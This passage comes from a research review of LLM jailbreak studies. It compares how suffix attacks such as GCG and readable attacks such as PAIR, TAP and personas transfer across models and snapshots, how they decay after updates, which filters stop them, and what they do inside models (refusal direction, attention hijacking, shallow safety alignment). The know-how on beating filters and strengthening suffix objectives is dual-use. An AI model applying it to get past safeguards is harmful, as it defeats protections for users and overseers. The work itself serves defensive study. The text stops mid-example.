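Part of SequentialBreak's lead over GCG comes from having 36 tries to GCG's 15. In a single pass, where each variant gets one try, SequentialBreak succeeded on 82% of requests to GPT-4o with three tries, and GCG on 13% with five, so the extra tries explain very little of the gap on that model. On Claude Sonnet 4, the single-pass rates were 16% for SequentialBreak and 1% for GCG. SequentialBreak's 60% success rate on that model comes mostly from repeated tries.

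Other choices limit how well the table's results apply to current systems. The researchers switched off Claude Sonnet 4's reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem before it answers. The results might differ with it on. They also avoided the strongest commercial models because almost no attacks worked on them in pilot runs, which is consistent with the zeros FAR.AI recorded for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

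Five of the attacks were also tested on two smaller models of a newer generation, this time with HarmBench's 200 requests. On Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, SequentialBreak worked on 99.5% of requests and the DSN suffixes on 28.5%. On GPT-5.4-mini, SequentialBreak worked on only 7.5% and DSN on 2%. Adaptive did best on that model, at 74%, though it had barely worked on GPT-4o. This test has no success rates for the requests without an attack, so the attacks with low rates may have done no better than asking directly.

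Adaptive is hard to classify because it combines a template with an optimized suffix, but the researchers' filter tests suggest that it reads mostly like ordinary text. A perplexity filter, which rejects prompts that look unnatural, cut the success rate of DSN suffixes from 93% to 1% on Vicuna and from 94% to 2% on GPT-3.5, but left Adaptive at 100% on both. The filter also had no effect on SequentialBreak or the ban on refusal phrases. Lin and colleagues found much the same with Llama 2 13B, where a perplexity filter eliminated GCG's remaining successes but lowered PAIR's success rate by only 3 points.

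Other filters have the opposite effect. Prompt Guard 2, a small Meta classifier for detecting jailbreak attempts, completely stopped Adaptive and the ban on refusal phrases, but DSN suffixes still worked on 60% of requests to Vicuna and 71% to GPT-3.5. The same prompt could therefore succeed on one service and fail on another built on the same model, depending on which filter each service runs.

On GPT-4o, the fourteen attacks in this comparison that use templates or are written by a language model had an average success rate of 37%, and the four that consist only of a suffix averaged 13%. Semantic jailbreaks transferred better on average, but their results varied widely. Six of the fourteen did worse than a plain request, and three succeeded at least 87% of the time. A persona copied from 2023 and a translated request both scored 0%, while a disguised task scored 98%.

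## What happens to each kind when a model is updated?

In HarmBench, hand-written jailbreaks worked on about a quarter of requests to the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo but on hardly any to the November 2023 version. OpenAI offered both versions under the same product name, so a persona prompt can stop working even when the attacker sends the same text to what looks like the same model.

### Snapshots and names that move

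A snapshot is one fixed version of a model, which the developer usually labels with a date. For example, gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 is the version of 13 June 2023. Developers also offer undated names such as gpt-3.5-turbo, which point to whichever snapshot the developer has chosen as the default. On 16 February 2024 OpenAI switched that name from the June 2023 snapshot to one from January 2024, skipping the November 2023 snapshot, so anyone sending prompts to gpt-3.5-turbo began getting replies from a different model.

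Liu, Cong and colleagues (2023) note in *Robustness Over Time* that OpenAI emails customers about some changes and makes others without notice. A tester who records only "GPT-3.5" may not know later which model produced the result.

A new release of an open model is a separate set of weights, so people who downloaded the old version still have it, along with its weaknesses.

### Four changes that can end an attack

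A developer can block the exact text of a jailbreak, for example with a blocklist. In *All in How You Ask for It*, Takemoto (2024) argues that hand-written jailbreaks are easy to block because their number is limited. A reworded prompt should still get past such a block.

A developer can also extend the model's refusal training. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned an open model, Qwen2 7B Instruct, on about 20,000 general safety examples. PAIR's success rate fell from 83% to 14% and TAP's from 84% to 9%, but GPTFuzzer's fell only from 86% to 56%. The training also lowered the model's accuracy on a sentiment test from 84% to 52%.

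A separate filter can stop an attack without any change to the model. *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested eight models behind Prompt-Guard, an earlier release of the Meta classifier in the *CASCADE* tests. The average success rate of hand-written personas, and of nearly every automated attack that starts from one, dropped to about zero. TAP, which doesn't start from a persona, dropped only 5 percentage points, to 59% of questions.

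Finally, the model may change for reasons unrelated to jailbreaks. The November 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5 often did not follow the answer format that Liu and colleagues asked for, and it scored 19% on a sentiment test, compared with 87% for the June snapshot. A model that follows instructions less well may also be less likely to play a character. The researchers suspect that safety systems OpenAI announced around that time caused the poor scores, but they could not check this.

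An outside tester can separate some of these causes by sending more than the old prompt.

| Change | Lightly reworded prompt | Other signs |
|---|---|---|
| Exact text blocked | Works again | Other jailbreaks work as before |
| Refusal training extended | Usually fails | The model may refuse harmless requests in the same framing |
| Separate filter added | Depends on the filter | The service may report a block, and the same model may comply on another service |
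| Model changed for other reasons | Does about as well as the original | Results on harmless tasks change too |

Rewording the prompt is a fairly good test for the first cause. The third is easy to identify only when the service reports a block, as Anthropic's did for the plain requests in the FAR.AI tests. A filter that returns an ordinary-looking refusal is hard to distinguish from new refusal training. A single release can combine several of these changes, and only the developer knows which.

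Changing the text around the user's message can have a similar effect. Takemoto added a short reminder to behave responsibly before and after each question to GPT-3.5. The success rate of hand-written jailbreaks fell from 51.3% to 35.9%, about as much as it had fallen between the June and November 2023 snapshots. The rate for prompts newly written for the model fell only from 81.0% to 75.4%. A tester who saw these drops after an update could easily conclude that OpenAI had retrained the model.

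### A measure of decay

A raw fall in success rate can mislead, because an update may also change how often the model answers plain requests. A better measure divides what the attack adds after the update by what it added before:

decay ratio = (ASR after − baseline after) / (ASR before − baseline before)

A ratio of 1 means the attack adds as much as it did before the update, and 0 means it adds nothing. Both snapshots must be tested with the same requests, judge and number of tries.

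In an invented example, plain requests succeed 10% of the time on the old snapshot and 15% on the new one. With a persona, the rates are 60% and 35%. The persona used to add 50 points and now adds 20, so the ratio is 0.4, meaning the old text has lost 60% of its effect. (Dividing the raw rates, 35 by 60, would give 0.58.) If the attacker then writes a new persona for the new snapshot and reaches 55%, that persona adds 40 points, so the ratio for the method is 40/50, or 0.8, a loss of 20%.

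The ratio is unreliable when the attack originally added very little, because dividing by a small number amplifies noise. It can also exceed 1 if the new snapshot refuses more plain requests but is as easy to jailbreak as before.

### Old prompts and fresh ones in 2023

Three studies followed dated snapshots of OpenAI's models over time. The models are from 2023 and 2024, so the studies are now mostly of historical interest.

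Takemoto compared the March, June and November 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 on 390 questions that OpenAI's policy ruled out, on topics ranging from malware to stock tips. The questions and the hand-written jailbreaks came from the collection by Xinyue Shen and colleagues. Takemoto tried 24 jailbreaks on each question and counted a success if any worked. The success rate fell from 77.2% in March to 66.1% in June and 51.3% in November.

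Takemoto's own attack asks the target model to reword the question in gentler terms, then sends the rewording back to it, with up to 25 attempts per question. The attack generates new text for every snapshot, so it tests whether the method transfers rather than whether a fixed prompt does. Its success rate stayed above 80% on all three snapshots.

The November snapshot also answered 34.4% of the plain questions at least once in 25 tries, so the hand-written prompts added only 17 percentage points and the fresh rewordings added 47. If the baseline had been the same in March, the decay ratio for the hand-written prompts would be 0.39. On a second set of 50 plainly harmful requests, the hand-written prompts worked on 8% in November, PAIR on 54% and the rewordings on 80%.

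The fresh prompts succeeded partly because they suited the target model. When Gemini Pro did the rewording for GPT-3.5, the success rate fell from 81.0% to 65.1%. Takemoto also acknowledges that repeated softening can change a question's meaning, so the judge, itself a GPT-3.5 model, may have counted some answers to milder questions as successes.

### The switch of February 2024

Chu and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through their undated names every two weeks, using 160 forbidden questions and only attacks that need no access to the model's internals. Every attack except PAIR became less effective on GPT-3.5 on 16 February, the day the name moved to the January 2024 snapshot. The hand-written personas and most of the encoding attacks largely stopped working, while GPTFuzzer and TAP became only a little less effective.

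The effectiveness of jailbreaks on GPT-4 hardly changed over the same period, apart from small declines for one "developer mode" persona and for Base64. But the name "GPT-4" referred to the June 2023 snapshot throughout, so these results don't show that jailbreaks survive updates to the model.

Small fluctuations continued on GPT-3.5 after the switch. Chu and colleagues suspect that OpenAI kept adjusting the model, but measurement noise could also explain the changes. In a separate check, their GPT-4 judge disagreed with human labels on about 5% of replies, which would be about eight replies out of 160.

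It is also unclear whether each test used new prompts from PAIR, TAP and GPTFuzzer or reused the old ones. If the prompts were new, PAIR's stable results show that the method still worked after the model changed, but not whether its old prompts did.

Liu and colleagues tested ten dated snapshots with the same question set. Their description suggests that each attack adapted to the snapshot it was attacking. They reported how often each model rejected the questions; the table instead gives the percentage of questions the model did not reject.

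| Snapshot | No attack | GPTFuzzer | PAIR | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | 29 | 86 | 75 | 71 |
| GPT-3.5, November 2023 | 0 | 44 | 64 | 61 |
| GPT-3.5, January 2024 | 3 | 75 | 77 | 71 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 46 | 79 | 50 | 38 |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 9 | 66 | 45 | 31 |
| GPT-4, January 2024 | 15 | 46 | 32 | 21 |
| GPT-4, April 2024 | 31 | 86 | 37 | 28 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 46 | 78 | 89 | 79 |
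| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 32 | 54 | 78 | 73 |
| GPT-4o, November 2024 | 28 | 45 | 78 | 65 |

The first and third rows are the two snapshots on either side of the February switch. PAIR and TAP did about as well on both, and GPTFuzzer lost 11 points, much as in the biweekly tests. This agreement is reassuring, but the results are not independent because three researchers worked on both papers.

An attack that fails on one snapshot can work again on the next. The November 2023 snapshot, which the switch skipped, was the hardest GPT-3.5 version to jailbreak, and its successor was easier to jailbreak with all three attacks. GPT-4 also became harder to jailbreak until January 2024 and then easier in April, when GPTFuzzer succeeded more often than it had on the June 2023 snapshot.

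Successive GPT-4o snapshots became steadily more resistant to jailbreaks, but mostly to GPTFuzzer, which builds on hand-written prompts. GPTFuzzer's success rate fell from 78% to 45% in six months, while PAIR's fell from 89% to 78%. After subtracting the success rate without an attack, the decay ratio is 0.53 for GPTFuzzer and 1.15 for PAIR. PAIR added slightly more to the success rate in November than in May because the model had become stricter with the questions when asked without an attack.

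That calculation depends heavily on the baseline, which is the least certain part of the table. Chu and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 answered 44% of the same questions without any attack, far more than any GPT-3.5 snapshot did here. In HarmBench, plain requests succeeded more often on the November 2023 snapshot than on the June one, whereas in the table their success rate falls to zero. The studies used different judges, and HarmBench used different requests, but disagreements this large make any single decay ratio a rough estimate.

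### Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5

The best recent comparison of versions is the FAR.AI test of 1,000 random and 500 expert-built jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues ran it on Grok 4.3 in the week of 29 June 2026 and on Grok 4.5 two weeks later. The expert-built set contained ten universal biological jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had at least as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3. The random set also contained more universal jailbreaks overall for Grok 4.5.

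The same framings carry requests from all five domains, so blocking particular texts or training the model to refuse a particular framing should have lowered the counts in every domain. Only the biology count fell, which rules out both explanations and suggests a change tied to the subject of the request, such as a filter for biological content or extra refusal training on it. The counts don't show which of these it was.

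The size of the improvement is less clear. A modest drop in success could have pushed all ten below the 75% cutoff for a universal jailbreak. In a check against human labels, the scorers also missed a third of the successful biological jailbreaks, more than in any other domain. The two models had different reply length limits, but Timm and colleagues found signs of cut-off replies in fewer than 0.1% of cases under the shorter limit.

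Timm and colleagues also tested the previous Claude and GPT models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and found no universal jailbreaks on either model or its successor, so these pairs can't be used to measure decay. Any large fall must have happened earlier. They credit more than a year of work on layered defences, which Anthropic deployed with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and OpenAI with ChatGPT Agent two months later.

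### What is known about suffixes

None of these studies followed GCG suffixes across snapshots of a closed model, where gradients are not available. A tester can still send a closed model a suffix made on an open one, but in the main experiments by Chu and colleagues, suffixes optimized on Vicuna worked on 44% of questions to GPT-3.5 and 36% to GPT-4, compared with 44% and 38% for plain questions. These suffixes therefore gave no advantage that an update could remove.

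The HarmBench results come closest to the missing test, because Mazeika and colleagues sent suffixes from the same four open models to two snapshots of GPT-3.5. The suffixes beat the plain request by 29 points on the June 2023 snapshot and by 21 points on the November one, a decay ratio of 0.71. The frozen TAP prompts had a ratio of 0.40, and the hand-written jailbreaks went from 9 points above the plain request to 32 points below it. On this evidence, the suffixes lasted better than either kind of readable prompt.

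That comparison is limited because the hand-written jailbreaks had been circulating online, while Mazeika and colleagues made their own suffixes for a paper published in 2024, so OpenAI probably had no chance to block or train against those suffixes. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* included two suffixes published in 2023 but doesn't report their success rates separately. A proper test would send the published suffixes, unchanged, to successive dated snapshots while the older snapshots are still available.

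Open models allow the other half of the test, rerunning GCG on each new release. Chu and colleagues ran several attacks directly on three generations of Meta's small chat models. Because these are separate releases, they differ more than snapshots of one product do. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Attack | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 31 | 39 | 39 |
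| AIM persona (fixed text) | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| GCG | 56 | 51 | 48 |
| AutoDAN | 58 | 52 | 50 |
| PAIR | 48 | 46 | 41 |
| LAA, a template plus a suffix found by random search | 88 | 88 | 55 |

GCG's advantage over the plain question shrank from 25 points to 9, PAIR's from 17 to 2, and AutoDAN's from 27 to 11, so the gibberish method did not fade noticeably faster than the readable ones. The differences are small, and the baseline for Llama 3 varied by about 13 points between runs. GCG fell much more steeply from Llama 2 to Llama 3 in tests by Huang and colleagues, whose requests were harder to get answered. Their IRIS loss more than reversed that fall, so most of it came from GCG's objective rather than from a general resistance to suffixes.

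LAA could extend this kind of test to closed models, because its random search doesn't need gradients. When Chu and colleagues ran it directly on each model, it succeeded on 100% of questions with GPT-3.5 and 74% with GPT-4. Rerunning it on each new snapshot would show how well a suffix search keeps working after updates, if the tester also ran the template alone to measure how much the suffix adds.

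## What do the two kinds of attack do inside a model?

Researchers can study what a jailbreak does inside an open model, which success rates don't show, by recording the activations as the model reads it, altering them, and seeing whether the reply changes. Much of this work measures how far activations lie along the refusal direction, the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and on harmless requests. Success rates can still show whether an attack stopped working after an update.

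### Finding the refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found a direction that controls refusal in each of 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and recorded its activations at the template tokens, the markers between the user's message and the model's reply. For each pairing of layer and template token, they subtracted the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones, which gave many candidate directions. They then tested the candidates on a smaller set of other requests and kept the one that controlled refusal best with little effect on the model's other behavior.

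Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose a model's activations average (6, 5) on harmful requests and (2, 2) on harmless ones. Dividing the difference, (4, 3), by its length, 5, gives a refusal direction of (0.8, 0.6). If a new request has activations (7, 4), its score along that direction is 0.8 × 7 + 0.6 × 4 = 8. This is close to the harmful average of 7.8 and far from the harmless average of 2.8, so the model will probably refuse.

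Removing the direction means subtracting the part of the activations that lies along it:

x′ = x − (x · r̂) r̂

where x is the list of activations, r̂ is the length-1 direction and the dot stands for the multiply-and-add sum above. For this request the result is (7, 4) − 8 × (0.8, 0.6) = (0.6, −0.8), which has a score of zero.

When Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction from models' activations at every layer and token, the models began to answer harmful requests they had refused. Adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

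They also edited some models' weights so that the models could no longer produce the refusal direction. An edited Qwen 7B complied with 79.2% of HarmBench requests, about the same as the 79.5% that GCG reached with a separate suffix for each request. The edited Llama 2 7B Chat complied with 22.6% with its default system prompt and 79.9% without it, so the direction isn't the only thing that can prevent a harmful reply.

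Each model has its own activation space, so the 13 directions are not interchangeable. But refusal in each model depends largely on a single direction, so an input that moves activations away from refusal in one model has some chance of doing the same in another.

Later work suggests that a single direction is a useful but incomplete measure of refusal. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* describes the same method working on two more recent models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. But according to *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety in many languages, Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal and found that they differed, though steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests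 and refusing harmless ones.

### How a suffix moves a request away from refusal

Arditi and colleagues took a suffix that worked on Qwen 1.8B Chat and ran each of 128 harmful requests through the model on its own, with the suffix, and with a random string of the same length. The activations lined up strongly with the refusal direction for requests on their own or with the random string. With the suffix, the alignment fell to about the level of harmless requests. The result comes from a single suffix on a very small model.

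Ball and colleagues tested the idea at a much larger scale, using Qwen 2.5 3B, Llama 3.2 1B, Vicuna 13B and Llama 2 7B Chat. For each of 100 harmful requests, they ran GCG from 100 random starting points, which gave 10,000 suffixes per model. They then took three measurements using a, the model's activations at the end of the plain request, and a′, its activations when the suffix is added.

- Refusal connectivity is a · r̂, the plain request's score along the refusal direction.
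- Suffix push is a · r̂ − a′ · r̂, the amount by which the suffix lowers that score.
- Orthogonal shift is the length of the rest of the move from a to a′, at right angles to the refusal direction.

In the two-number example, suppose a suffix moves the request from (7, 4) to (2, 4). The request's refusal connectivity was 8 and its new score is 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 4 = 4, so the suffix push is 4. The whole move has length 5, so the orthogonal shift is √(5² − 4²) = 3. The request now scores closer to the harmless average than to the harmful one.

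Ball and colleagues paired every suffix with the 99 requests it wasn't made for, for a total of 990,000 pairings per model. They fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of success change with each of several measurements. Each number below is the change in the logarithm of those odds when one measurement rises by one standard deviation and the others stay at their averages.

| Measurement | Qwen 2.5 3B | Vicuna 13B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.2 1B |
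|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal connectivity | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 (not significant) |
| Suffix push | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
| Orthogonal shift | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |

A value of 3.05 multiplies the odds by about 21, which would raise a 1% chance of success to about 18%. Suffix push matters most on every model except Vicuna, where the request's refusal connectivity matters more. The regression accounts for about 69% of the variation on Qwen but only 19% on Llama 3.2, so these measurements miss much of what makes a suffix work on Llama 3.2.

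The orthogonal shift is harder to interpret. When it was analyzed alone, a larger shift was associated with more transfer on all four models, but in the joint regression its coefficient is negative for Vicuna and Llama 2. Suffixes that push hard against refusal probably tend to move the activations in other directions too, so the association found for the shift alone may be due to the push against refusal.

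Ball and colleagues found that a suffix made for one request was only slightly more likely to work on similar requests than on dissimilar ones. They measured similarity using the model's own activations and, separately, an independent model that compares meaning. Similarity accounted for at most 5% of the variation, so a suffix seems to act mainly on refusal itself and not on the topic of the request.

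These results are only correlations, so they also changed the measured quantities deliberately. They reworded each request ten ways, and the versions that lay further along the refusal direction were slightly harder to jailbreak, with correlations of −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2. They also changed GCG's loss to favour suffixes with a larger push. On Llama 3.2, the success rate over 40,000 pairings rose from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best setting, but fell below the original rate when they weighted the new term heavily. Favouring a larger orthogonal shift raised it from 1.5% to 2.7%, in a test with only 2,000 pairings. These gains are in the predicted direction but much smaller than the increase from 2% to 58% that Huang and colleagues got on Llama 3 with their IRIS loss, which also uses the refusal direction.

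Suffixes optimized on Llama 3.2 worked better on Qwen than Qwen's suffixes did on Llama 3.2. Ball and colleagues describe Llama 3.2 as the more aligned of the two, and suffixes that overcome stronger refusal training may be more powerful. Qwen may also be an easier target, since it was the easiest of the four models to jailbreak with its own suffixes. For suffixes transferred from Llama 3.2 to Qwen, a larger push was again associated with more success. In the other direction, there were too few successes for the regression to detect a relationship.

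### How a suffix drowns out the request

The model generates its reply right after the template tokens, so the activations there strongly influence how the reply begins. Those tokens take in information from earlier text through attention, which mixes weighted contributions from earlier tokens into each token's activations. Arditi and colleagues looked at the eight attention heads (units that each do this mixing separately) that contributed most to refusal in Qwen 1.8B. These heads normally drew on the harmful request, but with the suffix present they drew mostly on the suffix.

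Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) studied this effect in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, using 1,200 GCG suffixes for Gemma 2 2B, each optimized on a single request. They tested the suffixes on 741 harmful requests. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%.

To find out which part of the model's processing mattered, researchers took 1,000 successful jailbreaks and blocked the attention from the suffix to the template tokens. Nearly all of the jailbreaks then failed, while blocking the suffix's influence on other parts of the text only occasionally made a difference. In the reverse test, they copied the attention output at the template tokens from a successful jailbreak into a failed attempt at the same request, and most of the failed attempts then succeeded.

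To measure how much the suffix contributes, they define a dominance score:

dominance = (s · y) / (y · y)

In one layer, y is the total attention output at the last template token, and s is the part of y that comes from the suffix. The suffix's dominance is s·y/‖y‖², and the dominance scores of all parts of the prompt add up to 1. If y = (3, 4) and s = (3, 3), the suffix's dominance is 21/25 = 0.84, which leaves 0.16 for the rest of the prompt. A suffix hijacks the context when its dominance is far above that of the other parts.

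Ben-Tov and colleagues appended GCG suffixes and other text to the same harmful requests. The GCG suffixes had over 1.5 times the dominance of the other text, which included random words, formatting instructions and a handwritten jailbreak demanding an agreeable opening. With the GCG suffixes, the harmful request's contribution almost disappeared. A suffix could plausibly push activations away from refusal this way, since the template tokens receive little information about the request that would have triggered refusal.

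Suffixes that hijacked more strongly also tended to be more universal. Across 350 suffixes, the rank correlation between average dominance and the share of requests a suffix worked on was 0.55 in the layer with the strongest link, which leaves much of the variation between suffixes unexplained. The correlation also held among prompts that the model refused, so strong hijacking isn't just a by-product of success.

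When Ben-Tov and colleagues added a term to GCG's loss that rewards hijacking, the average suffix's success rate across requests rose from 11% to 21% on Gemma 2, from 2% to 9% on Llama 3.1 8B, and only from 35% to 39% on Qwen 2.5 1.5B. These rates are for the source model, so they don't show whether suffixes that hijack more strongly also transfer better to other models.

Weakening the hijacking made the attack succeed less often. While the model was running, the researchers scaled down the strongest 1% of the attention links from the user's message to the template tokens. On a set of GCG prompts that originally succeeded about 60% of the time, the success rate fell to 9% on Gemma 2, 16% on Qwen 2.5 and 24% on Llama 3.1. Scores on a general knowledge test dropped by a point or less. The set didn't include readable jailbreaks, so this test doesn't measure how well the method would work against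 them.

### Why the first few tokens of a reply matter so much

GCG's loss covers only the opening of the reply, but a model that starts to comply usually continues. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue that this is because safety training mostly changes the first few tokens a model generates.

Llama 2 7B Chat began 96.1% of its replies to a set of harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Its pretrained version, which has had no safety training, gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the same requests. When Qi and colleagues forced the pretrained model to begin its replies with a refusal phrase, the rate of harmful replies fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. A developer could therefore make a model look safe mostly by training it to begin its replies with a refusal.

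"Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep" tests whether safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a model's reply. It compares the probabilities that pretrained and safety-trained models gave to each next token in harmful answers. For both Llama 2 and Gemma, these probabilities differed sharply over the first few tokens and much less after that. The safety-trained Llama 2 7B Chat continued harmfully 42.1% of the time when its reply began with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and 57.0% of the time with the first forty.

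The probability of a harmful answer is a product:

p(harmful answer) = p(its first few tokens) × p(the rest, given those tokens)

The probability of a harmful reply that opens affirmatively is the probability of the opening times the probability of the rest given that opening. Training can make this product tiny by lowering only the first probability. GCG's loss raises the first probability again, and the second is still high because training barely changed it. An affirmative opening is therefore a good stand-in for a whole harmful reply.

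Qi and colleagues attribute the shortcut to how developers train models. People writing example conversations don't write replies that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. Once a model has learned to refuse, its own replies almost never begin harmfully, so training that rewards or penalizes those replies doesn't penalize the model for continuing a harmful beginning.

They tried to fix this by training Llama 2 7B Chat further on 256 examples in which a harmful answer breaks off into a refusal. When the model was given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the rate of harmful continuations fell from 42.1% to 2.8%. GCG's success rate fell from 65.6% to 19.0% on AdvBench and from 36.5% to 18.4% on their own set of requests. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used a training method that suppressed unsafe tokens deep into the reply about 2.7 times as strongly as standard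 training did, and the models resisted supplied openings better.

GCG still worked on nearly a fifth of requests to the retrained model, so a suffix seems to do more than produce an agreeable opening. Ben-Tov and colleagues also found that on Gemma 2, even when they supplied an agreeable opening themselves, adding a GCG suffix made a harmful reply more likely than adding a meaningless one did. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that the activations at template tokens inserted partway through a harmful reply clearly marked the text as harmful, while the activations at the reply's own tokens did so much less clearly. That would explain why a suffix that dominates the template tokens has such a large effect.

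Readable attacks can exploit the same shortcut. Wei and colleagues tested a GPT-4 prompt that tells the model to begin with cheerful agreement, which targets the same first tokens that GCG optimizes for. If most developers train models in a similar way, this shortcut could partly explain why both kinds of attack transfer.

### Do readable jailbreaks take the same route?

An earlier study by some of the same researchers compared many kinds of jailbreak directly. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, collected 25 types, including personas, poems, style instructions and GCG suffixes, and ran them on two sizes of Vicuna, Qwen1.5 14B and MPT 7B. For each type that worked well on a model, they computed a jailbreak vector:

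jailbreak vector = mean over requests of (activations with the jailbreak − activations without it)

The vectors for most pairs of types pointed in broadly similar directions, with cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 (1 means the same direction, and 0 means no relation). The GCG prompts each had a different gibberish string but formed their own cluster, so different strings had similar effects inside the model.

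They then took jailbreaks that had worked and, while the model was running, subtracted the vector from a different type of jailbreak. Subtracting the GCG vector stopped every jailbreak on the Vicuna and Qwen models, and most of the other vectors left fewer than 5% working. A random vector of the same size left 57% to 71% working. Adding a jailbreak vector to plain harmful requests also produced jailbreaks 27% to 93% of the time, compared with 0% to 19% for a random vector.

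Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery take this as evidence of a shared mechanism, but it is stronger evidence of a shared result. If every successful jailbreak ends up moving the activations away from refusal, every jailbreak vector will contain some of that movement, and subtracting any of them will push the model back towards refusing. Arditi and colleagues made models refuse even a question about yoga by adding the refusal direction, so a refusal after steering need not mean that the steering undid what the jailbreak did.

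Their test of one possible mechanism gave less clear results. Successful jailbreaks usually made the model's activations less similar to a harmfulness direction computed from matched harmful and harmless questions. But the size of the drop in similarity didn't predict success. Poems and distracting side tasks caused the largest drops but weren't the most effective attacks, while the Evil Confidant persona worked on 97% of requests to Qwen with a smaller drop. On MPT the drop was much smaller overall. Some personas may work because the model follows instructions even when it still represents the request as harmful, which would fit Wei and colleagues' account of competing objectives.

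Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about shared mechanisms. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests on five open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. They then trained probes, which are small classifiers, to predict from a model's activations at the end of a prompt whether the jailbreak would succeed. On attack types that appeared in training, the probes were right at least 70% of the time on every model and over 80% on three.

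When the researchers left one attack type out of a probe's training data and tested the probe on it, accuracy was typically below 70% and often worse than guessing. The exception was the Mistral model, which they describe as having no safety fine-tuning. They conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different features of the prompt. But part of the failure may come from too little data. On Llama 3.2 3B, the best attack succeeded on only 14% of requests, or about 42 prompts, which gives a probe little to learn from.

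These two studies conflict less than their conclusions do, because they tested different things. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery tested whether the same push on a model's activations could restore refusal for many types of jailbreak. Kirch and colleagues tested whether the same cues separate successes from failures for each type. Both results could hold if attacks rely on different features of the prompt but cause the same loss of refusal. In that case, we could not tell from this shared effect whether two attacks transfer to the same models.

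A harder disagreement is over whether the model still represents a jailbroken request as harmful. Arditi and colleagues note that Zou and others found that suffixes barely changed a model's representation of harmfulness, while their own refusal direction was strongly suppressed. *Minionese* describes a possible reconciliation from Zhao and colleagues (2025), who found separate directions for harmfulness, at the end of the request, and for refusal, at the template tokens after it. A suffix could then suppress refusal while the harmfulness signal remains. But Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery still found a drop in harmfulness when they computed the harmfulness direction from the whole request instead of only its last token, though the drop was smaller than with the last token alone on every model except MPT.

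Every experiment described here on what a jailbreak does to activations used an open model with at most 14 billion parameters, and the hijacking results come mainly from one with 2 billion. Only the evidence for the refusal direction itself extends to larger models, with up to 72 billion parameters. The evidence for closed models is indirect. The IRIS loss, built around Llama 3's refusal direction, raised the success rate of gibberish suffixes on GPT-4o from 2% to 22%, which would be surprising if refusal worked completely differently in GPT-4o.

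## Which pairs of models are open to the same attacks?

In 2023, Zou and colleagues guessed that their suffixes worked well on the GPT models because Vicuna, their main source model, was trained on ChatGPT's replies. If a model trained on another's replies also picks up its weaknesses, an attacker could choose a source model by checking which model's replies it was trained on.

The paper's results fit this guess only in part. A suffix made on Vicuna alone worked almost as often on Google's PaLM-2 as on the GPT models, though it took more tries per request. Adding Guanaco to the source models greatly improved transfer to Claude 1, which the guess doesn't explain. The closed targets were few and their training data are private, so nobody could tell whether the attacks transferred because of shared replies or for other reasons, such as weak refusal training.

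A better test needs many pairs of open models and a measure of how alike two models are. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) ran such a test in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, using 20 models: seven from Meta's Llama 3 series, seven from Google's Gemma family and six from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series. The models range from 500 million to 70 billion parameters.

### Measuring jailbreaks and models

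Angell and colleagues applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, which gave 10,329 prompts. They sent every prompt to every model and collected ten replies each time, or about 100,000 replies per model. GPT-4o-mini then scored each reply from 0 (a refusal or useless) to 1 (fully helpful with the harmful request). They summarize the ten scores in two ways:

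jailbreak strength = average of the ten scores

jailbreak success = highest of the ten scores

If nine of ten replies score 0 and the other scores 0.8, the strength is 0.08 and the success is 0.8. For nearly one prompt in five, the same model gave at least one reply that scored 0 and another that scored 1, so a test that collects only one reply can easily miss a working jailbreak.

Comparing two models' activations is harder, because the lists of numbers have different lengths. The smallest Qwen model uses 1,024 numbers per token in each layer and the 70-billion-parameter Llamas use 8,192. Angell and colleagues borrowed a measure from earlier work by Huh and colleagues that avoids the problem by comparing neighbours. They gave each model 10,000 harmless instructions and recorded its activations at the end of each prompt, about 80% of the way through its layers. For every prompt, they listed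 the 100 other prompts with the closest activations. Two models are similar if their lists mostly agree:

similarity = links that appear in both models' lists / links that appear in at least one

Here is an invented example with four prompts and one neighbour each.

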